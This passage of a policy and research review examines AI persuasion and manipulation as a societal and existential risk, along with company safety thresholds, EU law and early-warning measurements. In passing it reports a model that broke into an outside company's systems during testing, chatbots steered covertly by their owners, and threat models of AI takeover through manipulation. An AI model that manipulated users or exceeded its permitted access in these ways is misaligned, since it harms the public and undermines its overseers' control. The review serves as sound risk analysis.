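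The step from partisan hostility to a government that can't act is particularly uncertain. Even if the hostility paralyses government, feeds may account for little of the paralysis, because the hostility predates them.

The argument seems stronger for pandemics, because a small minority can affect the result. Suppose a disease stops spreading once 90% of people are immune through vaccination, and 92% are willing to have the vaccine. If false claims put off another 4% of the population, coverage falls to 88% and outbreaks continue, even though average beliefs have hardly changed. False content mainly reaches a small, motivated group, which is usually reassuring, but less so when success requires nearly everyone's cooperation. Even then, a continuing outbreak is very far from an existential catastrophe.

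Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen do not claim to measure the overall effect of AI. They mostly leave aside its benefits, which could include chatbots that correct false beliefs about vaccines. In their tentative ranking, they give particular importance to tension between states, which bears on five of the six sources of existential risk they consider.

### Small harms that accumulate

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, contrasts "decisive" risk, in which a superintelligent system causes a sudden catastrophe, with "accumulative" risk, in which many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until another shock causes an irreversible collapse.

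She illustrates this with an imagined crisis in 2040, after years of worsening manipulation, insecurity, surveillance, economic instability and rights violations. An AI-driven cyberattack cuts power across three continents, and financial markets collapse. Years of deepfakes and targeted disinformation have left people too divided to restore order. Governments fail to coordinate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

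In this scenario, manipulation hinders the recovery from the blackout but does not cause the blackout itself. Experiments support the premise that AI can spread persuasive falsehoods. They do not show that it could make rational public discussion "nearly impossible", as it does in the scenario, or that distrust on that scale would prevent governments from restoring power and order.

Much depends on whether societies repair damage more slowly as it accumulates. A simple model, which is not Kasirzadeh's, makes this clearer:

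damage next year = damage this year × (1 − repair rate) + new damage

If AI adds 2 units of damage a year and society repairs 10% of the accumulated damage each year, damage levels off at 20 units. If the repair rate falls to 5%, it levels off at 40. A society that collapses at 30 units would survive in the first case but not in the second, although AI adds the same damage each year in both. Kasirzadeh argues that accumulated disruption reduces a society's capacity to correct itself, but nobody has measured the repair rate or the point of collapse.

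Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, makes a related argument in which AI causes several kinds of harm, the harms make one another much worse, and together they cause or amount to an existential catastrophe. For example, inequality might leave people alienated and more open to disinformation. Disinformation might then prevent them from agreeing on what the problems are, which would make every other harm harder to fix.

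Bales's best-supported claim is that AI can cause several harms, and the evidence for it includes experiments on persuasive falsehoods. For his claim that these harms could interact, he relies on historical comparisons, such as how COVID-19 overloaded British institutions. He accepts that the final step is speculative, and notes that disinformation campaigns have plausibly had little effect on elections so far. He aims only to show that the danger deserves investigation, so he concentrates on what could go wrong, much as NASA studies ways a mission could fail. This is a sensible way to find dangers, but it can't show how likely they are.

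This argument is also only partly about narrow systems. Bales assumes that AI will come to match or exceed people at many tasks. He describes three routes to catastrophe. Manipulation contributes most clearly to one of them, an extreme concentration of power, because disinformation makes it harder for institutions to intervene. The other two, a gradual transfer of decisions to AI and a takeover by AI systems that seek power, both require much more than skill at persuasion.

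The argument in *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) depends even less on manipulation. Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments and economies serve people partly because they need people's work, and that this need will disappear as machines replace humans in almost every role. In their account, influence over culture and behaviour makes resistance harder but is not the main cause of disempowerment. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) points out that evidence on such slow processes is scarce, especially on how they affect individuals.

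### Leaders, officials and small electorates

Small groups are easier to sway because fewer people have to change their minds. Suppose one conversation in 25 changes a vote, roughly the rate at which Americans in the 2024 experiment reported a change in voting intention. Overturning a majority of 1,000 votes takes 501 switches, or about 12,500 conversations. Overturning a majority of 20 takes 11 switches, or about 275 conversations. On a committee divided five to four, talking once to each member of the majority would have a fair chance of reversing the decision:

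1 − 0.96^5 ≈ 0.18

This assumes that committee members are as persuadable as ordinary voters, that the effect lasts until they vote, and that nobody argues back. And most small electorates decide matters that could not lead to a catastrophe. The worrying cases are small, powerful groups, such as a cabinet or the leadership of a governing party.

The persuasion experiments recruited members of the public, so they are only indirect evidence about Ngo's mind-hacking. Beating expert debaters by a few points is far from controlling someone's decisions. The lead also came from making many claims quickly, and a busy minister can stop reading. Leaders usually have advisers and settled views on familiar questions, but they may have neither on an obscure technical subject, and people who know less are easier to persuade.

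Officials who rely on an AI assistant could be more exposed to manipulation. One obstacle in the eight-week covert experiment was that basic income rarely came up. An official might ask an assistant about the subject they are responsible for every day, and a slanted summary could influence them without containing any obvious argument, though this has not been tested.

Someone could also influence officials without out-arguing them, for example by sending thousands of AI-written letters that mislead them about what the public wants. Ngo's definition also includes coercion, and Bales notes that cyberattacks and inferences from personal data could supply material for blackmail. A leader can give in to blackmail without changing any belief, so the persuasion experiments don't measure this danger.

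Ngo expected leaders to get protection quickly because they are valuable targets. He argued that even a perfect imitation of a human on video would have to behave unusually to manipulate someone, and that software could flag this behaviour. Detection seems plausible for a dramatic attempt at mind-hacking, but less so for a slightly biased briefing.

### Objections to the catastrophic reading

#### People are hard to persuade

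*Risks from AI persuasion* gives an evolutionary reason for doubt. Humans who were easy to manipulate would have fared badly, so there should be few simple tricks that work on everyone. Americans' party leanings were also fairly stable from 2011 to 2017, when only about 5% switched between leaning Republican and leaning Democratic.

The same essay replies that human persuaders have limited time, while an AI companion could spend months with someone and influence them as much as a charismatic, opinionated partner does. It gives a 30% chance that developers could build such a companion early enough to matter, but calls its numbers "very made-up". Overall, it rates persuasion as perhaps a tenth as large a threat as AI systems with the wrong goals.

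The newer evidence shows that short conversations can change minds. It does not show whether long relationships do more, because the covert experiment contained only occasional remarks and the studies of companion chatbots did not look at political conversion.

Companies may also have little reason to build such persuaders. Engagement is easier to measure than belief and brings in advertising revenue, while persuasion usually needs someone to pay for it.

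#### Defences adapt

People learn to distrust unreliable sources, as participants did when a chatbot gave them bad quiz advice. When Grok began inserting political claims, users noticed within hours. Kokotajlo expected defences to improve but thought persuaders might learn faster, because their tools can draw on reactions from millions of people.

Defences against manipulation can do harm too. If people protect themselves by distrusting every argument from outside their own group, they will also reject true warnings. A society like this might be very hard to manipulate but still respond badly to a pandemic.

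#### Societies have survived propaganda before

Printing and radio also changed how ideas spread, and an argument that predicts disaster from every new medium would have been wrong many times. Kokotajlo answers that he is not predicting anything unprecedented. Public reasoning has improved and worsened before, and some historians link printing to Europe's religious wars and radio to totalitarianism.

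These examples show that a decline can be terrible without being permanent. A decline would be an existential catastrophe in itself only if it became irreversible. A reversible decline could lead to one only if it coincided with a danger that humanity has one chance to handle, which is why Kokotajlo's argument depends so heavily on timing.

Kasirzadeh considers a similar objection, that past civilisations collapsed without humanity dying out. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, citing the rapid global effects of COVID-19. But the pandemic also showed that an interconnected world can absorb a severe shock without collapsing.

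#### Talk of extinction distracts from present harm

A *Nature* editorial quoted in *Big bang, low bar* said that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 papers on existential risk from AI and found many bold claims with little support. They argue that such speculation hinders regulation of harms AI already causes.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether warnings of catastrophe draw attention away from present harms. They had 10,800 people read headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, present harms or benefits. According to the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, the warnings made people more afraid of a catastrophe, but people remained much more worried about present problems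 such as bias and job losses.

This is good evidence about the public's concern, but it doesn't answer Bareis and colleagues, who are worried about regulators. A legislature has limited time, and a bill on hypothetical disasters can displace one on existing harms even if voters care about both.

The objection is weaker against risk-factor arguments than against warnings about superintelligence. If feeds and chatbots endanger the future by damaging trust and judgement now, reducing the present damage also reduces the later risk. Kasirzadeh makes this point in arguing that researchers should stop treating social and existential risks as separate subjects. Reducing present harm and reducing later risk can still compete for funding, since a measure that helps teenagers sleep may do nothing for a country's response to a pandemic.

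## Where do companies and regulators set the threshold for serious harm?

A threshold is a stated level of capability or harm at which a company or authority commits to act. AI companies mostly set theirs at catastrophic harm, and the manipulation researchers have measured so far falls well short of that. The EU's ban on manipulative AI has a lower threshold but still requires significant harm, which is hard to prove. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), which governs online platforms, requires the least proof of harm. The European Commission used it three times in 2026 against the design of TikTok, Facebook and Instagram, but none of the cases appears to have reached a final decision.

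### Company thresholds

#### OpenAI

OpenAI published its first Preparedness Framework, the document it uses to decide whether a model is too dangerous to release, in December 2023. Persuasion was one of four risks it tracked and graded from low to critical. The critical grade, as quoted by the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, described a model able to convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests. Today's chatbots are far from that level. Even the AI that beat expert debaters won over only about half of the people who had opposed a policy, and it is much easier to say you support a policy than to act against your own interests.

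OpenAI removed persuasion from the tracked risks in April 2025. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company tracks a risk only if it meets five criteria:

1. Plausible: there is an identifiable path from the AI capability to severe harm.
2. Measurable: tests can follow the capability closely.
3. Severe: the harm could be thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.
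4. Net new: nobody could cause the harm at that scale or cost with the tools of 2021.
5. Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or nothing feasible can stop it.

OpenAI concluded that persuasion does not meet its criteria, but did not go through them one by one. Persuasion is probably measurable enough, since researchers can test it on thousands of people, which they can't do with bioweapons. The third and fifth criteria are much harder to meet. Slow damage to a society's judgement would meet the fifth only once nobody could repair it, and by then a threshold would be of little use.

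According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the company now handles persuasion through its rules for how models should behave, limits on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe, a research institute, told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a wider social and regulatory issue instead of a core risk. thezvi agrees that society needs to respond to persuasion but denies that this excuses OpenAI.

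In May 2026, OpenAI brought back part of the category in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it published to meet legal requirements in California and the EU. The framework covers "harmful manipulation", including influence operations and election interference. It also sets a much lower threshold for severe harm, which includes a risk of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident.

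However, the document has three tiers of capability for each of the other risks (cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control) and none for manipulation, so OpenAI has not stated a level of persuasive ability at which it would hold back a model. It calls its approach "exploratory" and prefers monitoring after release to testing beforehand.

Monitoring is a reasonable way to catch influence operations, and OpenAI has caught several. It works less well against persuasion that breaks no rule, and it can't reveal much about a model's effect on people who never realise they were influenced.

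The Preparedness Framework is still the foundation of OpenAI's approach, but in August 2026 the company announced that it was rewriting the framework. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the reasons involved hacking: one model might have reached the critical level for cyberattacks, and another had broken into an outside company's systems during testing.

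#### Google DeepMind

Google went the other way. Google DeepMind (2025) added a level for harmful manipulation in September 2025, five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion. The current version is Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published in April. A model reaches the level if it meets all of these conditions:

- It can "systematically and substantially" change people's beliefs and behaviour.
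- It can do so in identified high-stakes contexts, over the course of their interactions with it.
- The result could reasonably be additional expected harm "at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI.

A model should reach an "alert threshold" before it reaches the level itself. Staff then assess how close the model is to the level and plan a response. If they judge the risk acceptable and the level still distant, they may simply raise the alert threshold. Once a model reaches the level, Google will not release it until an internal body has accepted a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is tolerable.

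Google DeepMind (2026) tests both efficacy (whether a model succeeds in changing people) and propensity (how readily it uses manipulative tactics). Researchers first record participants' attitudes, then randomly assign each person to a model explicitly steered towards manipulation, a model not explicitly steered that way, or a comparison group without AI. Afterwards they measure attitudes again, give participants a chance to act on them, and explain what the study was about.

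This is a better test than asking people how persuasive an argument seems, because it measures changes in attitudes and behaviour. But it covers only the first condition well. A study can show that a model moved people's views on an investment by 10 points, but the framework does not specify whether 10 points is "substantial". The study also cannot show how much harm would follow if millions of people used the model. Estimating that requires assumptions about how many people the model reaches, how quickly the effect fades and what counter-arguments people hear, and changing any of these can greatly change the estimate.

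Two other features weaken the threshold. Google may treat a release as adding little risk if other public models are just as capable and have weaker safeguards. Many companies' models are persuasive, so each company could use the others as an excuse. The 2026 version also introduced a lower threshold for harm that is significant but not severe. Google set such thresholds for weapons and for models that might undermine human control, but not for manipulation. According to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, in the newsletter frontierrisk, the 2026 version was the only update the company published without a press release.

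Google justifies its relatively light approach by describing research on severe manipulation as early-stage and arguing that the harm would develop slowly and that society could defend itself. Evidence that the effects fade and that users notice crude steering partly supports this argument. The argument is less convincing for subtle steering, which people may not notice in time.

#### Anthropic and Meta

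In the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic acknowledged that highly persuasive models could be risky but set no threshold for them, because it thought the capability was not yet well enough understood. Meta's framework of February 2025 covered only cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. Both companies have other rules against deceptive uses of their products, but those rules do not commit them to withholding a model that becomes too persuasive.

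### The EU's ban on manipulative AI

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has prohibited certain manipulative systems since February 2025. It applies to narrow systems as well as general ones, and to those who use a system as well as those who sell it. To break the main rule, a system has to meet every one of these conditions:

1. Technique: it uses subliminal techniques, which work below a person's awareness, or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive" ones.
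2. Distortion: its objective or its effect is to materially distort the behaviour of a person or group, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
3. Changed decision: as a result, they decide something they would not otherwise have decided.
4. Significant harm: this harms someone significantly or is reasonably likely to.

A second rule covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation. It requires distorted behaviour and significant harm, but not a hidden or deceptive technique.

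According to the Act's preamble, the ban applies even if the company did not intend the harm, and the harm can accumulate over time. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

In other respects the Act is narrower than the definition from Susser and colleagues, because it requires harm beyond the distorted decision itself. Its preamble describes this harm mainly in terms of health and finances. The Act would probably allow a chatbot that tricked someone into exercising more.

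The changed decision is the hardest element to prove. Experiments compare groups, so they can show that more people chose something but not which of them would otherwise have chosen differently. If 50 of 100 people sign a petition after talking to an honest chatbot and 60 of 100 sign after talking to a deceptive one, the deception probably changed about ten decisions, but nobody can tell which ten. The Act's reference to groups may help, because a regulator could argue from the difference between the two groups. The regulator would still have to show that signing did significant harm.

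### The code of practice for the most advanced models

The AI Act also requires companies with the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". The European Commission's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, which is voluntary, explains how they can comply. Only one of its three chapters, on safety and security, deals with these risks, and it concerns only a small number of companies. METR (2025), a research group that evaluates AI models, has published a framework text linked to the code. The framework describes systemic risks as those that could foreseeably cause large-scale harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society at large.

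Harmful manipulation is one of the four such risks the code names. It means strategically distorting people's behaviour or beliefs by using persuasion, deception or personalised messages to target large populations or important decision-makers. This definition is closer to the worries about collective judgement than anything in the other texts here, because it mentions beliefs and does not set a minimum number of deaths.

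The code probably explains why OpenAI's 2026 document includes manipulation at all. Under the code, companies set their own thresholds, but they are expected to define measurable tiers of risk for each of the four named risks. Google's exploratory level is at least an attempt at such a tier. OpenAI has no tier for manipulation, so it is hard to see how its approach meets that expectation.

### Platforms under the Digital Services Act

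The DSA places extra duties on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. It has no numerical threshold for systemic risk. Instead, Article 34 tells these companies to look for four kinds:

- the spread of illegal content
- negative effects on fundamental rights
- negative effects on public debate, elections and public security
- negative effects relating to gender-based violence, public health and children, and serious consequences for people's physical and mental wellbeing

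The effects may be actual or foreseeable, and companies must consider how their recommender systems contribute to them. *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) explains that Article 34 requires companies to assess the risks diligently, and Article 35 requires them to take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against those risks. A platform can therefore break the law by assessing a risk carelessly, even if nobody proves that it harmed a particular user.

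The Commission relied on these duties in its preliminary findings of 2026.

| Date | Service | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| 6 February | TikTok | Addictive design, including infinite scroll, autoplay and a highly personalised feed |
| 10 July | Facebook and Instagram | Addictive design, including infinite scroll and autoplay |
| 6 November | TikTok | A "rabbit hole" effect, in which the feed keeps recommending similar and possibly harmful videos |

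In February, the Commission suggested that TikTok change the design of its app. TikTok called the Commission's findings "categorically false and entirely meritless" and said it would challenge them (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*). TikTok already offered screen-time limits, but the Commission seems to consider them insufficient. That view fits the American experiment, in which optional limits removed only about half of the estimated overuse.

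The Commission was more specific in its July findings, where it told Meta to turn off infinite scroll and autoplay by default (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU*). It also thought Meta had done too little about risks to users' mental health, including children's, according to *EU demands Facebook and Instagram dismantle 'addictive' design features* (Euronews, 2026). Meta has a formal right to respond before any decision.

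The fine can be as much as 6% of a company's global annual turnover. For Meta, that is about $12 billion. ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, reportedly hoped to earn as much as $186 billion in 2025, which would put its maximum fine at about $11 billion.

The November findings concern content as well as design. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* describes a feed that recommends more of whatever a user interacts with, even when the videos are about sadness, isolation or body image. Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' For You feed* (2026) reports that TikTok called these findings "fundamentally inaccurate".

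Dittmer (2026), in *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media*, notes that the findings echo two Amnesty International studies, which documented how TikTok's feed can lead children who engage with mental health videos to depressive and suicidal content. Amnesty also collected accounts from young people and bereaved parents. This is good evidence of what the feed can show a vulnerable child, and a reasonable basis for calling the risk foreseeable. It is much weaker evidence of how often the videos worsen children's mental health, because children who already feel low may be more likely to watch them.

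If the Commission's remedies go to court, TikTok and Meta could exploit the fact that few experiments isolate the effect of infinite scroll or autoplay. The companies hold the data that would settle the question and could run such an experiment in weeks. Because the law requires them to assess their own risks, it seems fair to count the lack of evidence against them.

A decision may take a long time. Isola told Stokel-Walker that after earlier findings the process had taken a year or more. Dittmer wants binding design rules instead of investigations into one platform after another. Such rules would be quicker to enforce, but a ban on particular features could miss whatever replaces them.

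### American juries

In the United States, a jury can set the threshold in an individual case. The main example is the $6 million Los Angeles verdict against Meta and YouTube, which both companies were appealing by July 2026. An academic told Stokel-Walker in February that TikTok had avoided a jury in one US case by settling.

The sum is trivial for companies this size, so the verdict matters mainly for what it suggests about other claims. An appeal court could still reject the legal theory behind it.

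The jury had to decide something that population studies can't settle, namely whether addictive design had harmed one particular young woman. Suppose 10% of teenagers would become depressed without a feed and 15% of those who use it heavily do. (These numbers are invented.) Even if the whole difference is due to the feed, the share of depressed heavy users who owe their depression to it is:

(15 − 10) ÷ 15 ≈ 33%

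On those figures alone, the feed is probably not the cause in any given case, although it has raised the number of depressed people by half. The share of cases caused by the feed passes 50% only when the feed more than doubles the risk. Plaintiffs therefore need evidence about their own lives, such as medical records or a history of failed attempts to stop using the feed. California's test makes their task easier, because the design must have been a substantial factor in the harm but need not have been the only cause or the main one.

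### Three test cases

The table applies the rules to a chatbot whose owner gives it a hidden political slant, a feed that ranks posts by predicted engagement, and a companion chatbot that makes users feel guilty for leaving.

| Rule | Slanted chatbot | Engagement feed | Clingy companion |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Google thresholds | Not reached | Not covered | Not reached |
| AI Act ban | Technique probably covered, but significant harm unproven | Doubtful | Best fit, particularly for children |
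| EU code of practice | Relevant if the model is among the most advanced | Not covered | Relevant if the model is among the most advanced |
| DSA | Only if part of a very large platform or search engine | Covered if the platform is large enough | Probably not covered |

#### The slanted chatbot

Company frameworks are poorly suited to this case because they mainly address misuse by outsiders, and here the owner is responsible. Google considers background checks and access restrictions sufficient against misuse by its own staff, yet xAI blamed Grok's "white genocide" claims on an unauthorised change to the chatbot's instructions. A framework can also do little to restrain a company whose leaders want its model to be slanted.

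Under Article 5, a regulator could probably show that the technique was deceptive by obtaining the hidden instructions or auditing the chatbot's answers. The later elements would be much harder to prove. Among 10 million users, the 1-point shift estimated in the covert experiment on basic income would be 100,000 votes, but that experiment could not rule out zero effect. It also isn't clear that voting differently counts as significant harm, because the preamble stresses harm to health and finances.

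If the chatbot is built into a very large platform, as Grok is into X, regulators can act more easily under the DSA. The platform has to assess foreseeable effects on public debate and elections. A regulator could fault it for failing to consider the chatbot's slant, and would not have to prove that anyone's vote had changed.

#### The engagement feed

The AI companies' frameworks cover advanced general-purpose models, so a recommender system falls outside them however many people it affects. Article 5 could apply in principle, but its first element may not be met. If a feed promotes infuriating posts because they draw replies, the harm may be a side effect of the ranking formula rather than the result of a "purposefully manipulative" technique. A regulator would have a better case if internal documents showed that staff knew about the effect and kept it because it raised engagement.

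The EU's Digital Services Act fits these harms best because it covers public debate as well as mental health, so the European Commission could also investigate whether a feed increases hostility between political groups. In its 2026 findings on TikTok and Meta, the Commission objected mainly to compulsive use and harmful content. A case based on polarisation would be weaker, because the measured effects are at most a few degrees on a feeling thermometer, a 0–100 scale of warmth towards a group. The law does not specify how large an effect must be to count as a systemic risk.

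#### The clingy companion

An AI companion that says it is hurt when the user says goodbye is using an emotional tactic to change the user's decision to leave, and the effect is easy to observe because the user either stays or leaves. This makes the first three elements of Article 5 easier to establish than in the other cases. If the user is a child, the rule on vulnerability may also apply. It is less clear whether that rule covers a lonely adult, because loneliness is not a listed vulnerability unless it counts as a social situation.

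Significant harm is still difficult to prove. If guilt keeps someone talking to a chatbot for five extra minutes twice a day, that adds up to about 60 hours a year. The preamble allows regulators to count such accumulated harm, but they would still need evidence that those hours damage the user's health or finances. Evidence that users grow more attached to the chatbot would not be enough.

The EU's older law on unfair commercial practices may be more useful here because it does not require significant harm. It prohibits companies from distorting consumers' decisions by misleading or aggressive means. A regulator could argue that pressing a customer to stay is such a practice, much as it might argue that a gym should not make it hard to cancel a membership.

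## Which measurements could give early warning?

The most useful measurement would probably be how often people encounter persuasive or hostile material in ordinary use, but outsiders can rarely measure this. Persuasion tests give earlier warning but reveal little about real influence. Surveys of polarisation and trust come closest to measuring the harm, but they usually detect it late and can't show whether AI caused it.

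### Milestones that many others depend on

Cremer and Whittlestone (2021), in *Artificial Canaries*, proposed a method for deciding what to watch. They named it after the canaries that gave coal miners early warning of bad air. It starts from one feared event, such as AI-driven election manipulation, and has three steps:

1. Experts list milestones on the way to the event. Researchers ask them only about their own fields, so a machine-learning specialist describes the limits of current methods and does not guess when advanced AI will arrive.
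2. The experts draw a causal graph, in which an arrow from A to B means that progress on A allows further progress on B.
3. They pick out the "canaries", which are milestones with many outgoing arrows and bottlenecks that block the only route to something important.

Cremer and Whittlestone sketched how experts might identify early warning signs, or "canaries", for the use of language models to manipulate voters. They would first ask people who run online influence campaigns what holds them back. These people might say language, because targets often stopped replying once they realised they were chatting with a bot. Machine-learning specialists, linguists and evolutionary biologists would then map the skills a more convincing bot needs, and vote if they could not agree. The paper's example of a canary is sentiment analysis, the ability to recognise feelings expressed in a text. No experts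 took part in this exercise, so it illustrates the method but does not test it.

Chatbots have since passed the language milestone. They can hold long conversations and out-argue champion debaters, but covert steering barely changed opinions in everyday use. A graph drawn today would still have many arrows leading from fluent conversation to convincing fake accounts, persuasive chatbots and companions that people confide in. It would also need a non-technical bottleneck, which is whether people discuss politics with chatbots at any length.

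Cremer and Whittlestone acknowledge that a mistaken graph could direct attention to the wrong research, and that mapping milestones might help developers reach them sooner. Milestones might also follow one another too quickly for anyone to respond. They would still set a low bar for calling something a canary, because watching a harmless milestone is a smaller mistake than missing a dangerous one. That is sensible while watching takes little effort, but people may start to ignore warnings after several false alarms.

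### Four kinds of indicator

#### Capability

Capability indicators measure what a system can do in a test. Google DeepMind runs persuasion tests on its own models, and academic teams compare models from several companies. Velez and colleagues report that one such comparison, by Chen, Kalla and Le, found that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet models tended to be more persuasive than models from OpenAI, Google or xAI. They also cite the AI Trials Observatory, a running review by Tappin, Hewitt and Hackenburg of randomised trials on how generative AI affects the accuracy of beliefs.

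TakeOverBench's *AI takes over using persuasion and manipulation* tracks the capabilities an AI would need to seize power by manipulating people. Its creators claim that such a takeover becomes possible once AI systems have all of them. That may be true, but "possible" covers a wide range of probabilities.

Capability tests can measure an AI directly before its release, but their results usually apply only if people pay attention to it. The tests can also miss deliberate steering. In the covert experiment on basic income, one change to the chatbot's instructions made it argue for one side, so testing the same model without that change would have shown nothing unusual.

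#### Exposure

Exposure indicators measure how much of what people see or read contains steering or hostility. Velez and colleagues propose that future evaluations of persuasion risk should measure exposure as well as persuasiveness. No organisation seems to publish such measurements regularly for the main feeds and chatbots. Academics have audited feeds on Twitter, X and Bluesky, and Anthropic analysed 250,000 American conversations with Claude from one week in September 2026.

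The share of conversations counted as political depends heavily on the definition. In Anthropic's analysis, 0.51% of conversations were about elections or voting, but 5.75% touched on politics, public policy or social issues. A company that wanted a reassuring figure could choose the narrower category.

Before releasing a change, a company can estimate users' exposure to persuasion. Velez and colleagues replayed users' earlier conversations through the persuasive version of their assistant and counted how often it would have raised basic income. The replay predicted fairly well who would later have more persuasive conversations. A company could run the same check on every new version of its chatbot, and an auditor could too if the company supplied the conversations.

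#### Outcomes

Outcome indicators measure the suspected harm itself. The American National Election Studies, an academic survey, has collected feeling-thermometer ratings of the parties for decades, and the polling company Gallup regularly asks Americans how much confidence they have in institutions. Agreement on basic facts is harder to track because someone has to choose the facts, and a question that divides people one year may be forgotten the next.

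These surveys are hard for a technology company to game. But they give little warning, many things besides AI affect the answers, and some changes, such as falling trust in a government, aren't clearly harmful.

#### Resilience

Resilience indicators measure how quickly a society notices and corrects mistakes. X runs Community Notes and publishes data on the notes, so outsiders can measure how long a correction takes to appear. If a note cuts later reposts by about 46%, as earlier research estimated, but appears when a post has already had 80% of the reposts it would otherwise get, the total falls by only:

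0.20 × 0.46 ≈ 9%

If it appears after 20% of them, the total falls by about 37%.

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues propose simulations that would stress-test institutions before they fail. For example, one could send a simulated public agency a growing number of AI-written submissions and record when its decisions start to get worse. The researchers worry that plausible content is becoming far easier to produce than to check, and such a test might show how much of it an agency can handle.

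A slowdown in corrections could give warning well in advance if damage builds up only after corrections slow, but nobody has shown that damage follows this pattern. The slowdown could also have causes unrelated to AI, such as volunteers losing interest.

| Kind | Lead time | Validity | Ease of gaming | Can researchers trace a change to AI? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Long, often before release | Weak as a measure of real influence | Fairly easy if the company chooses the version tested | Yes |
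| Exposure | Moderate, or longer with replayed conversations | Good if the definition is sound | Easy if the company chooses the definition | Usually |
| Outcomes | Little or none | Best, though some changes are ambiguous | Hard | Rarely without an experiment |
| Resilience | Unknown, possibly long | Uncertain | Moderate, since hasty corrections would look good | Partly |

### A loud alarm with little exposure

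The 2026 persuasion results show why a capability test alone can mislead. In a survey experiment by Velez and colleagues, one conversation about basic income moved opinion by 0.56 SD when the chatbot ran on DeepSeek V3.2 and by 0.82 SD when it ran on Claude Sonnet 5. Both models would have triggered a regulator's alarm set at 0.5 SD. But when the same two models powered a covert assistant, it rarely raised the subject and moved opinion by only 0.034 SD.

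The alarm would have been of some use, since it would have correctly identified models that can persuade people in long conversations. A regulator who also tracked exposure would have known that few users were having such conversations.

However, exposure can rise quickly even when the model does not improve. The researchers added economics prompts partway through, and without them it would have taken another 11 weeks for as many users to encounter basic income. An annual check on exposure could therefore miss a redesign that mattered more than a new model.

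### How many people it takes to detect a small shift

Suppose 50% of people would support a policy without an AI system and 51% would support it after using the system. To detect that difference by surveying one group of users and one comparison group, researchers need:

people per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two levels of support. The value 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and 0.84 gives the study 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the shift if it is real. With support at 0.50 and 0.51:

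7.84 × 0.4999 ÷ 0.0001 ≈ 39,200 people per group

Halving the size of a shift quadruples the number of people needed to detect it. If an election ends 50.2% to 49.8%, a shift of just over 0.2 points would have reversed it. Detecting a 0.2-point shift takes about 980,000 people per group, 25 times as many as a 1-point shift.

Surveying the same people before and after helps, because their earlier answers account for much of the variation in their later ones. If each person answers k times before and k times after, and r is the correlation between any two of their answers, the number needed is approximately:

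39,200 × (a − r² ÷ a), where a = [1 + (k − 1) × r] ÷ k

With one survey before and one after, a equals 1 and the multiplier is simply 1 − r².

| People needed per group | r = 0.6 | r = 0.8 | r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One survey, afterwards only | 39,200 | 39,200 | 39,200 |
| One before and one after | 25,100 | 14,100 | 7,400 |
| Four before and four after | 7,300 | 3,800 | 1,900 |

These savings assume that the effect is constant across the later surveys and that everyone keeps answering, but in practice many people stop. Stray and colleagues report that the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, the six-month experiment with reranked feeds, received 16,823 responses to its opening survey and 3,739 to its last.

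The basic income experiment shows how hard detection is in practice. It estimated that covert steering moved support by 1 point, with a standard error of 1.36 points. With that precision, the smallest shift it had an 80% chance of detecting was:

2.8 × 1.36 ≈ 3.8 points

Detecting a 1-point shift with the same design would take about 14.5 times as many people, or roughly 37,000. The researchers also asked one question about basic income every week, and none of the seven weekly surveys detected an effect, although each had more than 2,300 respondents. Only the longer set of questions at the end detected an effect, and it barely did so.

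Ordinary opinion polls are much less sensitive. A pair of 1,000-person polls has an 80% chance of detecting a change of about 6 percentage points. Polls also have no comparison group, so even a large change might be due to a scandal or a recession. Big platforms have enough users to detect far smaller effects and can randomise what those users see, but everyone else would need access to the platforms to do the same.

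### Who can get the data

Researchers have less access to platforms than they used to. Boutopoulou (2026), in *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*, notes that X withdrew its free research access in 2023 and that Meta closed CrowdTangle, a widely used transparency tool, the following year. Meta has since agreed, subject to court approval, to default time limits and late-night restrictions for American teenagers. Boutopoulou asks who will be able to check independently whether such measures work. Gardener (2026), in *Taskforce publishes final report on improving access to social media data*, reports that a British taskforce, whose research team includes Boutopoulou, found that researchers still face significant barriers.

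#### Article 40 of the Digital Services Act

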